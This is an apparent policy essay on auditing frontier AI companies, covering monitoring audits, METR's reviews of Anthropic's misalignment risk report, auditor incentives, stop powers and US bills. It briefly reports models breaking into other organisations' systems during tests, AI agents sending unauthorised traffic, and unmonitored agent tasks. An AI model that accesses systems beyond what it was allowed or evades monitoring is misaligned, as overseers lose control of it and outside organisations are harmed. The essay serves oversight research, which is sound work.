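A monitor that catches dangerous behaviour protects people only while the company keeps it running. Testing the model can't show whether the monitor is running, but an auditor can find out by comparing the company's claims with its records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also judge the developer's practices against relevant standards, with deep access to information that the company doesn't publish.

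Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its hardware and how it makes decisions, because some dangers don't show up in tests of released models. For example, someone may steal a model's weights, or staff may give an unreleased model too much access to the company's own systems. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the market they propose but also know its problems first-hand.

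### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims to monitor every task its AI agents carry out for staff. The auditor and the developer agree that the audit will cover one month of work in every team, and the auditor keeps the right to widen the scope if something looks wrong.

The auditor then needs a list of all the tasks. It asks for the records of computing use, because the monitor's own log leaves out unmonitored tasks. The records list 40 million tasks. The auditor picks 3,000 at random and finds a monitoring record for 2,940 of them. Most of the other 60 come from one research group, whose home-made tool bypasses the monitor.

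In its draft, the auditor finds that the claim is false. About 2 per cent of tasks, or an estimated 800,000 in the month, went unmonitored, and many of them involved the company's newest model. The company may correct factual errors in the draft. It shows that ten of the 60 unmonitored tasks the auditor found were empty test jobs, accepts the rest and connects the tool to the monitor. The auditor lowers its estimate to 1.7 per cent and keeps its conclusion.

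The public gets a summary, while the board and any regulator get the full report, including the name of the tool. Three months later the auditor takes a new sample, with extra tasks from the research group. The auditor's opinion lapses if the company replaces the monitoring system, because Brundage and colleagues think a finding should expire automatically when its assumptions stop being true.

Ordinary tests of the model would have missed all this. The company's claim would still have been false even if the model had behaved perfectly in all 60 tasks.

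Real reviews have followed parts of this sequence. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and in May METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that took the planned changes into account. METR promised another review if the final wording affected its opinion.

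Preparing for an outside check can uncover problems before the check begins. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, it found a fourth incident in a set that its search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

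### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can honestly report "no problems found" after searching the company's servers or after reading only what the company hands over. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to keep readers from giving both reports the same weight.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
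| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's word and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes little on trust and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would change the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor might accept the company's list of tasks. An AAL-2 auditor would compile the list from computing records and ask engineers whether any tools bypass the monitor. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to know that nobody had altered those records, which probably requires hardware that keeps tamper-proof logs.

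AAL-2 is enough if companies are mostly honest but careless or too optimistic. It would be a weak basis for a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat, so a deal like Plan A would need something much closer to AAL-4.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR published several assessments of Anthropic, and the terms differed a good deal.

| Published | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
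|---|---|---|
| 1 September: research ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit the summary |
| 20 October: misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else | Could veto publication or redact any part, but did neither |
| 5 November: automated research | The private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

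METR (2026) did the September work without pay. It was mostly a model evaluation, although much of the evidence came from the company.

The October review comes closer to an audit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. Anthropic makes this argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), claiming among other things that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

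Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing that the risk is low matters as much as its verdict. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it grows more capable. At the pace METR measured, the time horizon of AI models nearly doubled between mid-July and the review's publication. A company could accurately quote "METR agrees that the risk is low" and still mislead people about its next model.

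The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good reason to give outsiders confidential access, because an expert who had read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Still, the review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues could assess whether the argument made sense, but they could not check its premises against the logs. Because they reviewed only one document, even AAL-1 may overstate the level of assurance.

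METR had much better access in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

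Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since a detailed account of how a company accelerates its research could make the AI race faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take more of its reasoning on trust.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this kind of trust is a poor foundation for standards. Cotra thinks the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make standardised claims about risk and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. This objection is strongest for the question METR tackled in October and weaker for a claim such as "we monitor every task", which an auditor can check today.

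### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once. OpenAI made a similar promise that month, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic has since arranged with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice.

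An embedded team could notice things that a visitor would miss. It might hear in March that staff are skipping reviews to meet a deadline, rather than learn this from a report in August. It could also follow a model while the company trains it and uses it internally, which the 30-day American testing period does not cover.

But access does not give an auditor authority. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. A bank supervisor acts for a public body, and the bank can't remove the supervisor over an unwelcome report.

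Gyges also doubts METR's independence, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the problem remains. METR's reviews show that it can publish findings Anthropic would not have chosen, but not what would happen if a finding threatened a major launch.

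Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publication have already begun, and warn that embedding evaluators in companies may get people used to evaluation on the companies' terms. A firmer promise would give the evaluators a fixed term, let them alert a regulator without permission, and require the company to publicly explain any decision to remove them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft on its behalf. The FAA has too few engineers to examine every part, and the manufacturers know their designs best.

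This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Late in development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Key FAA officials did not learn how much it had changed, and Boeing assessed the system's safety itself under delegated authority.

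The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes Boeing's 2016 survey of its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 per cent said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Embedded evaluators, too, would face the risk that a product changes after approval. For example, an evaluator may approve a model that can read files, and the company may later let it run commands as well. It would help if major changes automatically triggered a new review.

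Embedded AI evaluators would not work for the company they check, whereas the people who checked the 737 MAX were on Boeing's payroll. But Boeing could not sell the aircraft without a certificate, and the FAA grounded it after the second crash. An evaluator inside an American AI company has no such regulator to turn to. Airliners also became extremely safe during the decades when the FAA relied on delegation, so delegation can work.

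### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

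1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from everyone involved.

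This structure is sensible and resembles how banks and other large companies manage financial risk. It also fills a gap, since Stelling and colleagues gave most of the safety frameworks they assessed a zero for internal audit.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

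Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had also commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers.

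The accord itself had no dates. After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| An announced plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
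| Minimum in-house standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent board members (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor has done anything useful. The audit itself has no deadline, and none of the commitments covers publication. The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Since these standards are internal, a company could write an easy one and pass it. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor would need a definition and a threshold to judge that.

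There is no stated penalty for missing a date. The task force's leaders have warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The government is a large customer, so companies may well take the warning seriously. But that pressure depends on the administration's mood, and the administration could just as easily protect a company it favours.

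### When the audited company pays

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid bad news.

Suppose an audit brings in $2 million a year, and a critical report raises the chance that the company will dismiss the auditor by 30 percentage points. The report's expected cost to the auditor is then 0.3 × $2 million, or $600,000. If the auditor keeps quiet about a defect, somebody may later discover it and penalise the auditor. Reporting the defect makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery times the penalty exceeds $600,000. If the chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must be more than $6 million.

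| Arrangement | Expected cost of bad news | Chance that someone catches a missed defect | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's fee at stake | $600,000 | 10% | $6 million |
| Five years' fees at stake | $3 million | 10% | $30 million |
| One year's fee, plus $3 million of consulting for the same client | $1.5 million | 10% | $15 million |
| One year's fee, with frequent rechecks | $600,000 | 50% | $1.2 million |
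| A third party assigns and pays the auditor | $0 | Any | $0 |

The model assumes that auditors don't care about the truth or their reputations, which is unfair to most of them, but it is still useful for identifying which reforms are likely to help. A small auditing firm couldn't pay a $30 million penalty, so beyond some point, larger fines achieve nothing. Rechecking more of the firm's work or changing who pays the firm would be more effective.

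An unpaid auditor can face the same problem, because it needs the company's permission to come back. METR took no fee for its September evaluation, but if Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of its influence and the knowledge that makes it useful.

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the remedy. Industrial plants there with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial that the researchers ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers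 repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many auditors had reported values just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

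The trial is unusually strong evidence that payment rules can corrupt an audit and that better rules can repair it. The reforms were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Auditing AI may also be harder than the trial suggests. A second engineer can put a probe into the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two competent experts may disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, which AI doesn't yet have.

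### Oversight of the auditors

The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 led the United States to change how it oversees financial auditors. Enron had hidden its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other services.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects samples of their work and can punish them. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through fees, so an audit firm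 can't threaten the PCAOB's budget by leaving.

Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States and found that those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to report serious weaknesses and doubts about a client's survival than those in countries that barred its inspectors. Still, in its 2024 inspections the PCAOB found significant deficiencies in about 39 per cent of the audits it reviewed, although it deliberately picks many of the riskier ones. Staff at the audit firm KPMG also obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

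Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need government approval. The idea seems right, but AI lacks two things that make the PCAOB work. Accountants had detailed rules long before Enron, so an inspector could tell whether an auditor had done poor work or had just been unlucky. Accounting firms also have thousands of clients. Even so, Enron's fees compromised Andersen's audit, though they made up only about half a per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue. With only six companies in the accord, an AI auditor might depend on one of them for a large part of its income.

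### Independent verification organisations and regulatory markets

Some American lawmakers want to create a licensed profession of AI auditors. An *independent verification organisation*, or IVO, is a private expert body, licensed by the government or another overseer, that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. California and Connecticut passed laws on IVOs in 2026. Kalkar and colleagues argue that support for the idea has grown faster than work on its details.

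Most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs) concentrate on frontier developers and catastrophic risks, but Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to help the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI. They want each finding to apply to a particular version and use of a system. If one model both drafts emails and screens job applicants, for example, only the screening might need an independent check.

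Brundage and colleagues think auditors should examine the whole company, while Kalkar and colleagues think they should examine particular uses of a model. Kalkar and colleagues have the better argument for a hiring tool, because the harm depends on how the employer uses it. But auditing one use of a model can't show whether a thief could copy its weights or whether staff are using a more dangerous version internally. A government will probably need both kinds of check, and should be careful not to treat a certificate from one as proof of passing the other.

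Developers have sometimes given evaluators few details and very little time. Kalkar and colleagues want the rules to guarantee enough access for a proper assessment while protecting trade secrets. They also want to separate the payer from the evaluator without burdening taxpayers. An intermediary could collect money from the industry and distribute it to qualified IVOs, much like the central pool in Gujarat. An oversight body, either part of a regulator or independent, would decide who qualifies as an IVO and check that they still do. The IVOs would not decide which risks deserve regulation.

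*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a larger role for private bodies. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators. They would write their own detailed rules and compete to find methods that work well at low cost. The government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

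A private regulator could change a test in a week and pay the salaries that attract experts, which would address the delays in standards and legislation. The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by holding every private regulator to the same outcomes. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) modelled such a market and found that paying regulators only for catching unsafe companies could backfire, because companies would adapt and the regulators would have little reason to improve their methods. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when one misses a danger it should have found.

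Outcomes are easy to check when failures are common. A government could compare the private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles, but catastrophes are too rare for this. If six AI companies operated for ten years without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent per company per year, by the formula for clean test results applied to 60 company-years. The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by more frequent events, such as near misses or defects that its own inspectors find on a second look. To do this, it needs inspectors who can carry out an audit themselves.

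## Who can stop a dangerous model

An auditor who finds that a company has switched off a safety monitor can report it, but somebody else has to decide whether the model keeps running. Few governments have given anyone outside the company clear authority to decide that. The European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and several bills in the US Congress would create a similar power.

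The timing of a stop matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall one after release.

### Five forms of stop authority

The table describes typical arrangements, and actual contracts and laws vary.

| Form | Who acts | On what evidence | How fast | For how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-restraint | An executive or the board | Whatever convinces them | Minutes to days | As long as they choose | None outside the company |
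| Contract | An outside supervisor | Whatever the contract specifies | Hours to days | A short period, unless an independent body extends it | The independent body or an arbitrator |
| Court order | A judge, when a government or injured party asks | Signs of a legal wrong and serious harm | Days in an emergency, otherwise months | Often until the case ends | A higher court |
| Emergency order | A minister or regulator | Credible signs of immediate danger | Hours to days | Days or weeks, unless renewed | A court, usually afterwards |
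| Licensing | A regulator | The developer's evidence of safety | At once, because the model waits by default | Until the regulator approves | The agency, then a court |

A company can act fastest because its engineers see strange behavior in the logs first. But if it stops alone, it takes all the losses while its rivals carry on, which is the argument for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally.

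A contract can give an outsider the power to stop a dangerous model without a new law. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a precedent from banking. When the United States had no central bank, New York's banks supervised one another through their clearing house, which inspected any member rumoured to be in trouble and could suspend or expel it. The paper acknowledges that a contract is weakest when it matters most, since a company facing a very expensive stop can withdraw or move the work abroad. Cloud providers and insurers could make leaving harder by supplying computing power or insurance only to companies that accept supervision.

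Courts are independent and give public reasons, but a judge can act only when somebody brings a case. In the United States, anyone who wants a preliminary injunction generally has to show that they are likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. That is hard to show when the harm has never happened before. A federal judge can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days, which is a short time to determine whether a model is hiding its abilities. Courts are better suited to simpler questions, such as whether a company broke a published promise.

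An emergency order is quicker, but it helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

Licensing differs from the other forms mainly in that a model can't be released until someone approves it, whereas otherwise it goes ahead unless somebody objects in time. The developer, who has most of the evidence, therefore has to make the case for release. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to this. It would require the most powerful developers to submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

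The drawback of licensing is that a slow regulator delays everyone. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, pointed out that a requirement to test models before release is only as effective as the testing agency's capacity allows. An agency with too few testers would have to choose between holding up safe models and approving models it had barely examined.

### What counts as a real stop

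Many companies could say that they have a process for pausing a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person on the inside can stop a project, and who is responsible if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems develop new AI too quickly for people to review?

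An answer to who can stop a dangerous model has to include a named person, a date and a number that somebody else can measure. It also has to say whether anyone has used the power to stop a model, or tested it with independent observers present.

The answer "Our safety board can pause any launch" would meet none of the criteria. An invented answer that meets them all might read: "Since 1 March, Maria Lopez has had the power to halt any training run. She has reviewed 40 decisions, changed six and stopped one. On 12 June, outside observers watched her halt a run in nine minutes." Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the six changed decisions more informative than the one stop. Many stops could mean that supervision is good or that the work reaching the supervisor is bad.

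For the second question, they propose a supervisor inside each company whom the company neither pays nor can dismiss. The supervisor could block only a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a set amount of computing power;
- releasing a model above a set level of ability;
- letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

This goes well beyond the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised, who can look and report but can't halt anything.

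Such a supervisor would need rules on what evidence justifies a stop and how long the stop can last. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a published record of every override. They also want someone to review the supervisor's decisions not to act. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

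The third question involves comparing how long a company takes to build a model, from the start of training until it is ready for release, with how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed in advance. Suppose a company needs three months to build each model and outsiders need four months to check it. If the company starts each model as soon as the previous one is ready, the second will be ready a month before the review of the first is finished, and the backlog will grow with each generation.

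Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, a company would publish in advance what reviewers have to finish before it takes the next step. Checking doesn't always have to be quicker than building, and they don't treat any ratio of the two as a danger line. The time it takes to understand a warning also matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

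For now, the paper proposes only that companies publish their answers, which any of them could do alone. A company could publish a name and answer well, yet still release a dangerous model. The binding stop would come later, in a contract that takes effect only when enough companies have signed. That condition is a sensible way to address the fear of going first, but it also lets one or two reluctant companies delay the rest.

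Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper's evidence is mostly a collection of fifty older practices, such as quarantine and football refereeing. These show that people have often found it useful to give someone the power to say no. As the paper acknowledges, they are weak evidence of how well that power would work on an AI system that can read the rules and plan around them.

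### Who has the power today

Europe has the clearest legal power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. The Commission can then ask the company to correct a breach, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

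The Act calls these steps requests, but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company that ignores them. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides, unless the matter is urgent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

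For a large company, 3 per cent of turnover is about eleven days' sales. A company that expected a launch to earn much more than that might accept the fine, so the power to take a model off the market is probably more important. That power also has gaps. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, which makes it hard for the Commission to act against a model that a Californian company uses only in its own laboratory. Models put on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

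In the United States, the June order explicitly does not impose mandatory licensing. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If so, American companies already wait for clearance in practice. A passing remark in a newsletter is weak evidence for such an important claim, but the pressure on companies that want government contracts makes it plausible.

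Informal clearance could stop a dangerous release. But the administration has not published its testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what evidence counts, how long officials may take or how a company could appeal. A company that objects to a delay has no formal refusal to challenge in court. If officials clear a dangerous model, it will also be hard to work out who made the mistake.

Most other governments are further from being able to stop a dangerous model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and nineteen other places that host no frontier developer. It looked for rules on four subjects: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents.

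Eleven of the twenty had at least one provision on every subject, but only five had more than one on each. Just 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on what they found, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so officials would usually have to wait for someone to misuse a model before they could act.

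Counting provisions is a rough method, since one strong law can achieve more than ten weak ones. These governments also have a valid excuse, because they can't license a company in San Francisco. They could still refuse to buy an unsafe model or ban its sale at home. But as Schwab and colleagues note, critics such as Anton Leicht consider even the EU's enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

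### Four proposals in Washington

Three bills now before Congress would set up a system for a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte first introduced in July.

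Anthropic has been circulating a weaker draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's main terms.

| Proposal | Who tests | What can trigger a stop | Who can stop the model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failing government safety standards, or unacceptable danger | The Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |
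| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | No approval | The regulator, by withholding a licence | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A finding of danger, without binding federal safety standards | The government | Stay in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom companies may pay | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | A court, at the government's request | Some lose force |

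Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company's own staff start using them, whereas MONITOR requires approval for release. SAFE AI would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to forbid fully automated AI research. This would address the danger in the faster scenarios, where the most worrying model is never released to customers.

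The case for government testers is also practical. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might test their models faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing. Supporters of private verifiers think competition will keep testing methods up to date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. However, a market with only about five customers may not be very competitive.

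The main weakness of SAFE AI is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, the time horizon METR measures for AI models would grow about 32-fold at its current pace. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack the embedded evaluators whose findings should guide that decision. Congress could partly fix this by giving government testers access immediately and leaving the detailed standards for later.

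Anthropic's draft AI safety bill covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were angry because they thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the same argument and calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

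The draft sets a fairly low bar for a catastrophe, at a risk to 50 people, but the word "imminent" is a problem. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into hardened company networks, but nobody has yet used it to do so. The harm is foreseeable, but a company's lawyers could reasonably deny that it is imminent. By the time they could no longer deny it, the attack might have begun.

The court's role is easier to defend because it would make it harder for a president to block a model out of spite, and judges can act within days when they have to. A better version might let the regulator act alone for the first two weeks.

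### The dispute over state laws

U.S. states regulated frontier AI before Congress did, so every federal proposal has to settle what happens to state laws. In June, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

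In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its override was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September again combined new federal powers with an override. That month, a coalition including the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) urged senators to set a strong national minimum and let states go further, which all three current bills do.

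Developers have a fair complaint about conflicting state rules, because they usually sell the same model in every state. But overriding those rules removes existing protection in exchange for a federal system that may be late or weak. A federal law could also be weaker than state law in some respects and stronger in others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws use a revenue test only to define "large" developers. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident, however, didn't require anyone to have suffered actual harm.

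It would make sense to treat orders to stop a model differently from demands for information. A company could not obey both a California order to halt a training run and a federal order to continue it, but it could write a separate incident report for each government. Congress could therefore give one federal body the final decision on stopping a model and leave the states free to demand more information.

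### When a delay is worth its cost

Whoever has the power to stop a model has to decide when to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of new frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test flags 40 of them, along with 95 safe models. The other 865 pass, including 10 dangerous ones. A flagged model has a 40 in 135 chance of being dangerous, or about 30 per cent. A model that passes still has a 10 in 865 chance, or about 1.2 per cent.

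Suppose a month's delay costs $100 million and prevents $50 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. Delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.2 per cent ($100 million divided by $50 billion). Both 30 per cent and 1.2 per cent are well above that, so on these numbers the regulator should delay every model, even those that pass, and the test makes no difference to the decision.

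This result depends on the assumption that a month's delay will certainly avert the harm. The developer might spend the month looking for the fault and not find it, or a rival might release an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If *C* is the cost of delay, *H* is the harm and *q* is the chance that the delay averts it, then delay pays when the risk is above

*C* / (*qH*)

With a 10 per cent chance of averting the harm, the threshold rises to 2 per cent. The test then becomes useful, because the regulator should delay flagged models and release the others. With a chance of only half a per cent, the threshold is 40 per cent, and the regulator should release even flagged models.

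| Assumptions | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag | Delay if the threshold is 0.2% | Delay if the threshold is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.2% | 30% | Every model | Flagged models |
| Only 1% of models are dangerous | 0.22% | 7.5% | Every model | Flagged models |
| 20% of models are dangerous | 5.3% | 67% | Every model | Every model |
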